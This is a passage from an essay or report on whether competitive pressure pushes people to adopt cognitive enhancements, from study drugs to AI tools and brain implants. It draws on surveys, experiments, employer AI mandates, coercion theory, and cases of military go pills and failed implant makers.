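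Prescribing can also change these figures without changing how many people take the drugs. Suppose 70 students in 1,000 take pills from friends, and 30 of them then get prescriptions. Nonmedical use falls from 7% to 4%, although 70 students are still taking the drug. Some of the 30 may have ADHD that doctors had missed, while others may have exaggerated their symptoms to get an edge. Such a shift to prescriptions may have happened to some extent in the United States, where medical use of stimulants for ADHD rose among teenagers between 2005 and 2023 while nonmedical use fell, according to *Current Medical Use of Rx Stimulants for ADHD Up in Teens* (2025).

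In Germany, estimates of how many students use cognitive enhancers run from under 1% to 20%, largely because researchers count different things. One survey found that 0.8% had ever used prescription stimulants to improve their thinking, and another found 4.5% for a wider range of prescription medicines. The 20% estimate, listed in *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, covers the past year and includes caffeine tablets. It comes from 2,569 students who answered a randomised-response question, the method that used birthdays to protect athletes who admitted doping. The questionnaire in *Physical and cognitive doping in university students using the unrelated question model* also counted caffeine tablets as "cognitive doping" but left out coffee and tea.

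Estimates of drug use also depend on how the question is asked. *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* reports that 8.9% of German surgeons admitted on an ordinary anonymous questionnaire to having ever used prescription or illegal drugs to improve their thinking. With a randomised-response question, the estimate was 19.9%. Some surgeons probably hid their drug use on the ordinary questionnaire, but careless answers could explain part of the gap. As in the doping surveys, such answers pull the estimate towards 50%, which distorts a low rate much more than a high one. If 4% of students had used a drug and one in five answered at random, the survey would put the rate at about 13%. *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* notes that randomised-response surveys of German students have in fact produced estimates as low as 4%.

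British and Irish students seem to fall within the same range. In *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest*, Singh, Bard and Jackson (2014) surveyed 877 of them in 2012 and found that fewer than 10% had ever tried modafinil, methylphenidate or Adderall to improve their thinking. About a third were interested in doing so, but most either hadn't heard of the practice or didn't care about it.

### How well do the drugs work?

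Enhancement drugs have small benefits in healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of the drugs' short-term effects on rested adults. Methylphenidate improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Its largest gains were in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12.

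An effect of 0.21 would lift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If two people picked at random took the same test and only one had taken methylphenidate, the one on the drug would score higher about 56% of the time. The advantage is real, but differences in ability and preparation can easily outweigh it.

Roberts and colleagues found no reliable effect of d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, and conclude that researchers can probably rule it out as an enhancer. That seems premature, because their average estimate for it was also 0.21, and the results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a gain of 0.47. The estimates for all three drugs may be too high, because 22 papers lacked usable figures and many of those had reported no effect. On the other hand, the volunteers were rested, and an earlier review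 found that modafinil did more for people who had gone without sleep, as students often do before exams.

Tests of memory and attention are also simpler than most skilled work. A 2015 review of modafinil suggested that the drug helps more reliably as tasks become more complex. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, found no such advantage when they gave 40 adults a hard puzzle, which was to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a bag's weight limit. Taking the items with the highest value per kilogram often fails. If the limit is 10 kg, for example, a 6 kg item worth $66 is worth more per kilogram than two 5 kg items worth $50 each, but packing it leaves no room for the other two, which are worth $100 together.

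Each participant did the puzzles four times, after taking methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. On the first two drugs, they spent longer on each puzzle and moved more items in and out of the bag. The increases with modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. With all three drugs, however, participants worked less systematically, and their average move added less value than it did with the placebo. They found the best solution about half the time with or without a drug, but the bags they packed on the drugs were worth slightly less overall.

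The drugs also tended to reverse the ranking. People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo were often below average on the drugs, while the weaker participants improved. If this happened in a real competition, the leaders would have a good reason to refuse the drugs. The study was small and used one kind of puzzle, so its results may not apply to an exam that mostly tests memory.

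Greater effort could explain why many users are convinced that the drugs work. In *Enhancement stimulants*, undergraduates who had taken the drugs reported benefits to their motivation as well as their thinking. A student who takes a pill and writes happily until three in the morning will probably believe that it helped, even if the essay is no better. Since people can also be drawn into a race by overestimating a drug's benefits, the weak effects measured in laboratories can't by themselves explain why so few joined in.

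### Does it matter what rivals do?

Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement*, ran an experiment to test how other people's use of a drug affects students' willingness to take it. They asked 1,742 students at four German universities to imagine being a student with an important exam coming up who learns of a drug that improves academic performance. Each respondent read one description, which varied at random in how many fellow students used the drug, how risky it was, how well the imagined student was doing and whether the university banned it. Respondents rated their willingness to take the drug from 0 to 9.

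*Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar experiment with almost 2,900 students. This time the drug was described as improving memorization, and the descriptions varied in how many of the student's friends and acquaintances used it.

| Change in the description | Effect on willingness | Experiment |
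|---|---|---|
| Half of fellow students use it, instead of none | +25% | Sattler and colleagues, 2013 |
| All fellow students use it, instead of none | +55% | Sattler and colleagues, 2013 |
| Half of friends use it, instead of none | +29% | Sattler and colleagues, 2014 |
| All friends use it, instead of none | +32% | Sattler and colleagues, 2014 |
| It triples what the user memorizes, instead of adding 5% | +33% | Sattler and colleagues, 2014 |
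| Possible side effects are severe, instead of mild | −36% | Sattler and colleagues, 2013 |
| The university bans it without a penalty | −29% | Sattler and colleagues, 2013 |
| The university bans it and fails users | −35% | Sattler and colleagues, 2013 |
| The student is in the top 5%, instead of the bottom 5% | −45% | Sattler and colleagues, 2013 |

In the 2013 experiment, other people's use clearly made students more willing to take the drug, but their willingness started very low, and most seemed far from any tipping point. Among respondents, 62.7% would not take the drug under any circumstances. The predicted average willingness was only 3.6 out of 9 even for the most tempting description, in which a struggling student's classmates all used a nearly harmless drug that the university allowed.

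Rivalry is also only one possible reason for the increase. A student whose classmates all use a drug may fear falling behind, may conclude that it must be safe and effective, or may stop thinking of it as wrong. The 2013 experiment provides some evidence against the last explanation. When all the other students used the drug instead of none, willingness rose by 55%, but respondents did not find its use significantly more morally acceptable. The experiment can't separate the fear of falling behind from greater confidence in the drug.

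In one experiment, willingness kept rising as use spread from half of fellow students to all of them, but in the other it barely changed as use spread from half of friends to all of them. This hints at a fear of falling behind, since fellow students are rivals in an exam and friends may not be. The experiments differed in several other ways, though. A better test would vary whether the exam was marked on a curve, because a classmate's higher score lowers a student's own grade only when there is a curve.

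Struggling students resemble the underdogs in models of doping, who need a drug to have any chance of winning, but they may be willing to take one because they fear failing rather than because they want to beat their rivals. In the 2014 experiment, students with more test anxiety and those who procrastinated were more willing to take the drug, while students' ratings of their own academic skills made no difference.

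Evidence from highly competitive places is suggestive but hard to interpret. According to The Carlat Report, Sean Esteban McCabe and colleagues surveyed about 11,000 students at 119 American colleges and found that about 7% had ever used stimulants nonmedically. They found higher rates at colleges with more competitive admissions, but also among members of fraternities and sororities and students with lower grades. Pressure to succeed might explain the higher rates at competitive colleges, but the higher rates in the other groups could reflect a social life in which pills are easy to get. There is even less evidence about work. The figures for German surgeons are high, but they don't show that competition was the cause, because there is no comparison with doctors in less competitive posts.

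Availability explains much of the difference between countries. Nearly half of the users in the Global Drug Survey got their drugs from friends, and nonmedical use was higher in countries that diagnosed more ADHD. Adderall is common in the United States but is not approved in the European Union. A friend with a prescription can supply the pills, set an example and reassure others that they are safe, so availability and imitation often go together.

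Some users may also be treating real attention problems. *Perceived cognitive performance in off-prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate* (Teodorini, Rycroft and Smith-Spark, 2024) surveyed 249 people through online forums. Those who took the drugs without a prescription reported more inattention and procrastination than those who didn't, but fewer everyday mental slips. A small London study described by PsyPost instead suggested that users had healthy attention and wanted to improve it. Self-reported symptoms are not a diagnosis, so the share of users with undiagnosed ADHD remains unknown.

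### What held the race back, and would it hold back implants?

The simplest explanation is that the drugs' effects are weak, since neither of the two lawyers in the earlier model adopts when the gains are too small to cover the cost. But weak effects don't seem to be the only reason. Among the German students, a drug that doubled how much they could memorize was no more attractive than one that added 5%, and tripling the amount raised willingness by only a third. So an implant that worked much better than the drugs might not start a race either.

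Even strength, certainty and popularity together might not be enough. Suppose students give an average rating of 1 out of 9 to a weak, unreliable drug that none of their friends use. Based on the 2014 results, a drug that tripled memorization every time and that all their friends used would score about 2.4 (1 × 1.33 × 1.39 × 1.32). But these are opinions about an imaginary drug, and students might feel differently after losing places to people who had used a real one.

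Moral and legal norms seem to have had a larger effect. In the 2014 experiment, willingness fell by about a third with each step towards disapproval on a seven-point scale. In the 2013 experiment, a ban reduced willingness even without a penalty, and adding a penalty made no significant further difference. Like some of the athletes surveyed about doping, many students seem to care about the rule itself. A profession that opposed implants early, while most of its members still disapproved of them, might therefore slow their spread without harsh penalties.

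Norms against drugs might not carry over to implants, though. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that enhancement drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training, but that the public sees them as a fundamentally different and less acceptable way to improve the mind. So part of the objection is to drugs themselves. An implant that had been used for years to restore speech to paralysed people might have a much better reputation.

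Health risks also deter people. In research by Franke and colleagues, about eight in ten high-school and university students said they would take a hypothetical drug that caused no lasting damage or addiction, but only 7.5% of respondents said they would take stimulants if their friends did. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing the danger would persuade many more people than peer pressure would. The health objection would be much stronger for implants that require brain surgery than for a pill. If a company could offer the same benefits without surgery, demand might rise quickly even if people felt no pressure from rivals.

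Caffeine shows that a weak effect doesn't prevent wide use when the other two barriers are low. It is legal, familiar and safe for most adults in ordinary amounts, and people worldwide use it to stay alert. Many also like the taste of coffee or want to avoid a withdrawal headache, so its popularity is not evidence of a race. In the model's terms, using it is worthwhile even if nobody else does. An implant as safe and cheap as coffee could spread in the same way, without any rivalry. But people who avoid coffee lose very little to colleagues who drink it, whereas refusing a much more effective implant could put someone at a great disadvantage.

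## Do people feel pressed to use AI, and would they accept an implant?

Some people use AI partly because others do. In one set of experiments, parents would pay over 60% more for a teenager's AI subscription if most other teenagers used AI than if few did. About half the parents would have preferred that no students use it. In polls, most Americans have said they would not want a brain chip. But people often use products they wish did not exist, so these polls are weak evidence of what they would do once their colleagues had chips.

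AI tools offer a way to observe such pressure now. Altman counted close friendship with a chatbot as a loose form of merger. A premium chatbot plan costs about $20 a month, free versions exist, and anyone can stop using one the same day. Rivals often can't tell who is using a chatbot, so, like athletes, they have to guess. A race to use AI can therefore start more easily than a race to get implants, and people can leave it more easily.

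### What employers demand

In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo calling effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" (Fortune, 2025). He told them they were welcome to try opting out but that he could not see it working: "If you're not climbing, you're sliding" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Shopify would also add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews.

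Remote, which makes software for managing staff, required its roughly 2,000 employees to take a five-hour AI course in paid time, according to Royle (2026), *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI*. Anyone who skipped it would fail to meet expectations in their performance review. "So everybody did it," said the chief executive, Job van der Voort. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had told engineers to start using AI coding tools within days, and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

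These are orders from an employer, not pressure from rivals. An engineer at Coinbase would have had to use the tools even if no colleague did. But an order can raise the standard for everyone, much as extra degrees did in Hirsch's account of the job market. Van der Voort said the course lifts the "foundational level" that Remote can expect of all its staff, so an employee who ignored AI afterwards would look worse than before. Still, the course took only five paid hours, and the employees may well have gained from it.

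Other employers measure AI use directly. Some require staff to log time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the Post that people can use many tokens without creating much value. A report he co-wrote found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to do just enough to comply. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved.

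An employee can quietly resist pressure to use AI by running a chatbot to meet a quota and then doing the work as before. Someone with an implant might also leave it idle, but would already have had the surgery.

### How many people use AI, and why?

AI use at work is growing quickly but is far from universal. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the third quarter of 2026, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures for the same quarter of 2025.

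| How often US employees use AI at work | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |

Nearly half of employees rarely or never use AI at work. In technology, 44% of employees use it daily, but in most industries only 8% to 17% do, so an employee in those industries has few rivals who use it daily. Having AI in the workplace isn't enough to make people use it, since 49% of employees said their organization had adopted it.

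In organizations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. The managers' support may encourage them to use it, or managers may be more supportive where AI suits the team's work. Gallup has also found that frequent users are twice as likely to fear losing their jobs to technology. Some may use AI because of that fear, and others may have become afraid after seeing what it can do.

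Students have taken up AI far more widely than they took up stimulants. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that over 80% of students at a selective American college were using AI for academic work within two years of ChatGPT's release. In a spring 2026 survey at one university, 84% used it at least once a week (levon003, *Research paper*, 2026).

AI saves students time even when nobody else has it, so high use alone doesn't show that they feel pressed. To detect pressure, researchers have to find out how a person's choice changes when other people's choices change.

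### Paying to be rid of an app

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues did this for TikTok and Instagram, in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers would later draw a random offer, and a student would quit and be paid that amount only if it was at least what she had asked for. A student who really needed $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on a $50 offer she would have liked. If she asked for only $20, she might have to quit for $30.

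The second question was the same, except that the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at the university to quit for money. The third was about a plan to deactivate all participating students' accounts at once, including the respondent's own. Students could say how much they would need to be paid to accept the plan, or how much they would pay to have it carried out.

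| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Quitting after others have been asked to quit | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would have to be paid to leave alone, but would pay for everyone to leave. In the earlier model of two lawyers, b is what adopting brings whatever others do, c is its cost, and p is what a person loses by refusing when others adopt. For TikTok, the third answer means that using the app along with everyone else is worth −$24 compared with nobody using it:

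b − c = −24

The first answer means that this is still $55 better than being the only one without it:

(b − c) + p = 55, so p = 79

By this rough calculation, other students' use of TikTok costs someone who stays off it $79 over four weeks, and the figure for Instagram is $53. People who didn't use the apps also seemed to feel such a loss. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of those not on TikTok and 56% of those not on Instagram would pay to have the app switched off across their campus. Among users who wanted the app gone but kept using it, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out.

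Some students might simply dislike technology companies, or seeing other people stare at phones. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike may explain part of the result, but they still wanted a substantial payment to give them up.

The share of users who are trapped is less certain. The payments suggest it is 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram, but when the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. Some of the gap could be because the payments were for a four-week break on one campus, while the question was about abolishing the app. Only about half the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those most attached to their apps may have dropped out. Even so, the experiment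 is unusually good evidence of a collective trap, because students had money at stake.

### Parents and the AI "rat race"

Some of the same researchers then studied AI tools. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent gave four prices, assuming that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. A random draw again gave them a reason to answer honestly.

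Parents offered $1.83 more for every ten-point rise in the percentage of other teenagers using AI, so they would pay about $11 more when 80% used it than when 20% did. That is an increase of over 60%, so more than a third of the price at 80% depended on other teenagers' use being that high. Parents would still pay most of that price at 20%, presumably because they expected the tool to help their child anyway.

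The researchers also told half the parents about a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, in which those who had used AI without restrictions did 17% worse in maths tests after losing access to it. Giving up AI may therefore not undo all its effects. Parents who heard about this study became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills. They still offered almost exactly as much for the subscription, but the share who would prefer that no student could use AI rose from 44% to 57%.

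Parents might pay more at 80% because they see other families' choices as evidence that AI works. The German experiments on study drugs could not rule out this explanation. Follow-up experiments on AI found that parents who heard that more teenagers used it did not rate it significantly better and were no less likely to favour a ban. These experiments had only 200 and 674 participants, so they could have missed a small effect, but they still make the fear of falling behind a more likely explanation.

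Parents' reasons also support this, though less strongly. Among those who favoured a ban but let their child use AI, about 20% said they did so because children who didn't use it would fall behind. This was the most common reason, but most parents gave others. The study's evidence that many would prefer a world without AI in schools comes from an unpaid yes-or-no question, whereas the TikTok experiment asked people to put a price on everyone stopping.

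An early draft was called *Steroids for the Mind?*, but AI use at school has spread much further than doping has in most sports. A subscription is cheap, many schools allow AI, and parents can see the benefit in this week's homework, while any harm appears later. With an implant, the greatest drawback, the surgery, would come at the start.

### What Americans say about brain chips

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in 2022, asked American adults about a computer chip that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. Twenty percent said they would want one, and 78% said they would not. More people thought widespread use would be bad for society (56%) than good (13%), and 63% said it would cross a line that people should not cross.

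Pew had asked a similar question in 2016, when 32% wanted a chip and 66% did not, according to McKnight's Senior Living. That question described the chip as giving people "much-improved cognitive abilities", which is a more attractive offer, so the fall to 20% may not reflect a change of mind. Both polls came before ChatGPT and before Neuralink had put a device in anyone's brain, so opinion may have shifted since. Some people who build AI are keen on the idea. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or similar technology can make them more intelligent.

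In the 2022 survey, 60% of respondents also thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, while 38% thought they would not. Many of those who said no to a chip must therefore have expected others to feel pressure to get one. But people can misjudge what others would feel, and respondents weren't asked whether they would give in themselves.

### Would the reluctance last?

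People who say no to a chip today are answering at a time when nobody has one. The TikTok users wanted $55 to quit the app on their own but would pay to have everyone quit, which shows how much other people's choices can matter. Some of the 78% would probably change their minds if most of their colleagues had chips. Whether the willing 20% could start such a shift depends on where the tipping point is.

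The number of people who would actually go first could also be much smaller than the poll suggests. Saying yes to a pollster commits no one to surgery, and some of the 20% would surely back out when a surgeon explained the risks.

People should stay reluctant to get implants for longer than they have with apps, because implants would cost much more. The $79 that others' use of TikTok imposes over four weeks comes to about $1,030 a year. Suppose an implant costs $50,000, lasts ten years and has no benefit beyond relieving this kind of pressure. It costs $5,000 a year before counting any medical risk, so pressure as strong as TikTok's would be far too weak to make people get one. A worker might still accept one to keep a job that pays $10,000 a year more than the next best one. Fear of missing out socially can get many people to use a free app they would rather avoid, but it would probably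 take a threat to their incomes to get many of them to accept an implant.

Much of the resistance also depends on the device's design. In Pew's survey, 59% said widespread use would be more acceptable if people could switch the chip's effects on and off, and 53% said so if it needed no surgery. Opinion also varied by use. People were almost evenly divided on chips that turn thoughts into text, with 32% in favour and 34% against, but 42% opposed and only 25% favoured using one to search the internet by thought. A removable headband that typed its wearer's messages would avoid most of what people disliked about the chip. It would also be cheap to try and easy to stop using, like the AI tools that parents buy for their children even though they wish schools would ban them.

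## Is adoption under competitive pressure voluntary, and can law protect refusal?

On most theories of coercion, someone who gets an implant to keep up with rivals has chosen it voluntarily, because nobody threatened them. The case is different for an employee whose boss orders her to get one, and a law could fairly easily protect her if she refused. But most existing rules on neurotechnology protect the data that a device collects, and few would help someone who didn't want the device.

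### Threats, offers and worse options

The modern debate about coercion began with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his conditions. Applied to implants, they imply that an employer coerces an employee if it wants to keep her from refusing an implant, credibly tells her that refusing will have a consequence she dislikes, and gets her to agree partly because she wants to avoid that consequence.

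A robber and a travel agent both attach a consequence to refusing to pay, since the travel agent won't provide the holiday. Nozick distinguishes the robber's threat from the travel agent's offer by comparing the result of refusal with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. Refusing a threat would leave the person worse off than this baseline, while refusing an offer would not.

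The baseline can be hard to pick. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick let the slave's preference decide which baseline to use. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, used the moral baseline and argued that a proposal coerces people only if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

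Rivals who get implants make no proposal of either kind. They worsen the options of anyone who refuses, but they demand nothing and may not know that person exists. A rival might even be an AI system. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing, so circumstances alone don't count. Competitive pressure can therefore be severe without being coercion.

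### An employee, a job-seeker and a patient

Suppose an insurance company tells a claims handler to get a brain implant or lose her job. Compared with the usual course of events, this is a threat, because she would otherwise have kept her job. Whether it is also a threat compared with the moral baseline depends on what an employer may demand. Kiener contrasts an employer who would fire a worker for refusing sex with one who would fire her for neglecting her duties. The penalty is the same, but only the demand for sex is illegitimate. Having brain surgery is not part of a claims handler's duties, so demanding it seems illegitimate too.

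Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that no statute or contract forbids, so there may be no threat if the baseline is the claims handler's present legal rights. A theory that defines coercion by people's rights therefore needs a separate argument for which rights they should have.

Under Wertheimer's test of alternatives, coercion also depends on whether the claims handler could find work without an implant. She can leave if ten other insurers would hire her without one, but not if they all demand it. Competition can therefore turn an order she could have ignored into a coercive one, even though the insurers never planned it together.

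Now suppose a graduate could once have earned $60,000 at one of these companies. Insurers have started to hire the fastest applicants, nearly all of whom have implants, and he must now get one too or take a job that pays $40,000 at most. Nozick later used an example about marriage to argue that choices like this are voluntary. Twenty-six men and 26 women all want to marry, and they agree on who is most attractive. The most attractive pair marry, then the next, until the last two must marry each other or stay single. Nozick considered their choice voluntary because the other 50 people acted within their rights. The other applicants were likewise entitled to get implants.

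David Zimmerman argued in *Coercive Wage Offers*, replying to Nozick, that a job offer can coerce if the employer is actively keeping the worker from something better. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. Insurers would be doing something similar if they agreed among themselves to hire nobody without an implant, but not if each chose the fastest applicants.

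Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even if the person making it hadn't caused the other person's predicament. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Feinberg considered this coercive because her alternative, letting her child die, is unacceptable. By this standard, an offer probably isn't coercive if the alternative is a $40,000 job, though it might be if the alternative is permanent unemployment.

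If the graduate's consent were invalid, a surgeon would have to turn him away, leaving him with the job he was trying to avoid. It makes more sense to accept his consent and object to the situation that led to it, since people in a collective trap can all choose voluntarily and still end up worse off.

The third person is a woman who has lost her speech to ALS and wants an implant to restore it. Her alternatives are worse than the graduate's, but hardly anyone would say that her surgeon coerces her. The surgeon gives her an option and takes none away. Bad alternatives alone therefore don't invalidate consent. Her consent would be much weaker, though, if nobody had told her what would happen to the implant if its maker went bankrupt.

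### Is it any different from learning to read?

People who can't read or use a computer have little chance of an office job, but few would say that literate people wronged them by learning to read. Employers require staff to take training courses, and Erler and Müller suggest that an order to wear a brain-monitoring headset might be no more objectionable. They write that an order to have an implant could infringe the right to bodily integrity, but they don't expect civilian employers to give such orders in the foreseeable future.

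Headsets raise other objections. Some Chinese schools caused controversy by trying an EEG headband that reports pupils' attention to their teachers. Erler and Müller are not convinced that this invades mental privacy, since a teacher may already call out a pupil who looks distracted. They give more weight to the worry that constant monitoring would feel oppressive, and they ask whether people have a right to let their minds wander at work.

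Bodily integrity gives the claims handler a strong complaint against her boss, but it gives the graduate a weaker one against his rivals, who have altered only their own bodies. He can complain instead that he must now risk his health to compete, whereas learning to read carried no such risk. Safety law already restricts this kind of competition. A roofer may not undercut rivals by working without a harness, even if he accepts the risk, because other roofers would then have to take it too. The comparison with literacy is more convincing for a safe device that makes nearly everyone better off than for brain surgery with a small benefit.

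### How an option can become a duty

When a tool becomes common, professionals may have to use it. A doctor who ignored X-rays today would be negligent, but doctors in 1890 didn't have them. In *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, Goold and Maslen (2014) asked whether a court could blame a surgeon for not taking modafinil, a drug that helps tired people stay alert, if she made a mistake through fatigue and harmed a patient.

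They concluded that this was highly unlikely. As *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects* summarizes their argument, English law has a strong presumption in favour of bodily integrity and treats failures to act less seriously than harmful acts. In a companion paper, *Obliging surgeons to enhance* (2015), they added that a patient would struggle to prove that the drug would have prevented the mistake.

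That last difficulty would shrink as enhancements improved. An English civil court generally treats a fact as proved if it is more likely than not. Suppose tired surgeons make 100 serious errors without a drug and would make 80 with it. The chance that the drug would have prevented any particular error is 20%, so the patient loses. If an implant cut the errors to 40, the chance would be 60%, and the patient would win on this point. The surgeon's protection would then rest on her right to refuse a bodily intrusion, so legislators have a good reason to put that right into statute before effective implants exist.

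*How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* describes guidance from Queensland Health, in Australia, suggesting that tired surgeons could take up to 400 mg of caffeine, the amount in five or six cups of coffee. Queensland Health preferred caffeine to modafinil because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get, but the paper points out that neither reason would stop it from recommending modafinil later. A suggestion is far from a legal duty, and public support for a duty looks weak. In a survey of 80 British students reported in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, only one agreed that people such as pilots and doctors might be morally obliged to enhance themselves.

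Workplace custom can oblige people to use enhancements that no court would require. The paper on electrical stimulation compares enhancement to long hours and drinking with clients, which many workplaces expect but don't write into contracts. A surgeon who refused an implant might never lose a lawsuit over it, but her hospital might stop giving her difficult operations.

In *When the boss turns pusher* (2008), Jacob Appel proposed leaving people free to enhance themselves while preventing employers and insurers from discriminating against those who refused. His model was the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, then a bill before the US Congress and now law, which bars employers from using genetic information when they hire, fire or set pay.

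Unlike most genetic information, an effective implant would change how much work an employee can do. A gene linked to breast cancer usually has no effect on how well a woman does her job this year, so an employer loses little by ignoring it. But suppose claims handlers can process 40 claims a day unaided and 60 with an implant. An insurer could set a quota of 55 without asking who had an implant, and within a few months nearly everyone left would have one. Appel's rule would stop the insurer from ordering workers to get implants, but preventing this outcome would require a law against the quota itself, which the insurer could defend by saying it simply wanted faster work.

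### Military pilots and consent under command

The US armed forces have for decades asked people under orders to consent to enhancement. American pilots on long missions can take dextroamphetamine, a stimulant they call a "go pill". Officially, taking it is voluntary in every service. Under Air Force policy, according to Stars and Stripes, a flight surgeon and the unit's commander must both approve the pills, and each pilot then gets four to six. The pilot decides whether to bring them on the flight and whether to take one in the air.

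Sawyer's *GO-NO GO Medication* (1996), a declassified order from the 1991 Gulf War, let pilots take go tablets at their own discretion, though each could have no more than two at a time. Colonel Sawyer, their commander, added that the drugs were no substitute for proper rest.

The Air Force also asked pilots to sign a consent form. The form drew public attention after two American pilots who had taken go pills mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers near Kandahar in 2002, killing four and wounding eight. It stated that taking the drug was the pilots' decision, but that a commander, advised by the flight surgeon, could find a pilot who declined it unfit to fly a particular mission.

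This may not be coercion by Wertheimer's test. Nobody has a right to fly a bomber while dangerously tired, so grounding an exhausted pilot doesn't leave him worse off than he ought to be. But a pilot's career depends on flying, and the officer who judges his fitness is also responsible for getting the mission flown. A pilot could reasonably suspect that refusing would count against him later, whatever was written on the form.

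Most pilots in the available surveys took the drug. *Fatigue in Aviation* reports that 65% of American pilots used it in the Gulf War, and that 97% did on sorties shorter than 17 hours in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nearly all the pilots in the Iraq figure said it helped, so high use doesn't prove that pilots were pressured. Navy pilots, by contrast, had used the pills only three times in the two years they had been allowed to, according to Military.com's *Navy: No to “Go Pills”* (2003), and otherwise relied on coffee and cola. Naval missions may have been less tiring, but the difference also suggests that commanders' attitudes affect whether pilots take a drug that is formally optional.

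Military officers seem to want refusal to be possible. In a survey of staff officers reported in *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, 74.1% agreed that personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take enhancement pills, though agreement was lower among those who had deployed more often. In the same survey, 91% thought that personnel should be free to decide whether to take part in research on such pills.

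An implant would make it much harder to limit consent to one mission. Dextroamphetamine has an average half-life of ten hours, so less than 4% of a dose remains after two days. A pilot who regretted taking it could refuse next time, but a pilot with an implant would still have the device at home and eventually after leaving the military.

### What makes it hard to stop later

A company can disappear while its products are still inside people, as the failure of the retinal-implant companies showed. Second Sight, in California, sold the Argus II, an implant that received signals from a camera mounted on glasses and let the user see patches of light and dark. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants. It stopped making them in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020.

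A 2022 investigation by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* found users who could no longer get repairs or reliable advice. One of them, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan, but his doctors couldn't find out from the company whether an MRI was safe with the implant, so he had a different kind of scan. Users whose devices failed could leave the dead electronics in their eyes or have another operation to remove them, but neither option gave them back the working implant they had agreed to.

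Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an experimental brain implant made by NeuroVista that warned her of seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her. When the company ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. A person who has merged with a device may therefore need a right to keep it as much as a right to have it removed.

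A financially healthy company could also exploit its users' dependence. Suppose an implant raises someone's salary by $10,000 a year and its software costs $1,000 a year. Once she has the implant, the maker could raise the annual fee to almost $10,000 and she would still lose money by cancelling. If her unaided skills have faded, so that without the implant she would earn $5,000 less than before she got it, the limit rises to $15,000. A fee between $10,000 and $15,000 would leave her financially worse off than if she had never had the surgery, but she would still pay it. Competition between makers would restrain the price of a headset, which she could easily replace, but it would do much less to restrain fees for electrodes that only one company's software can read.

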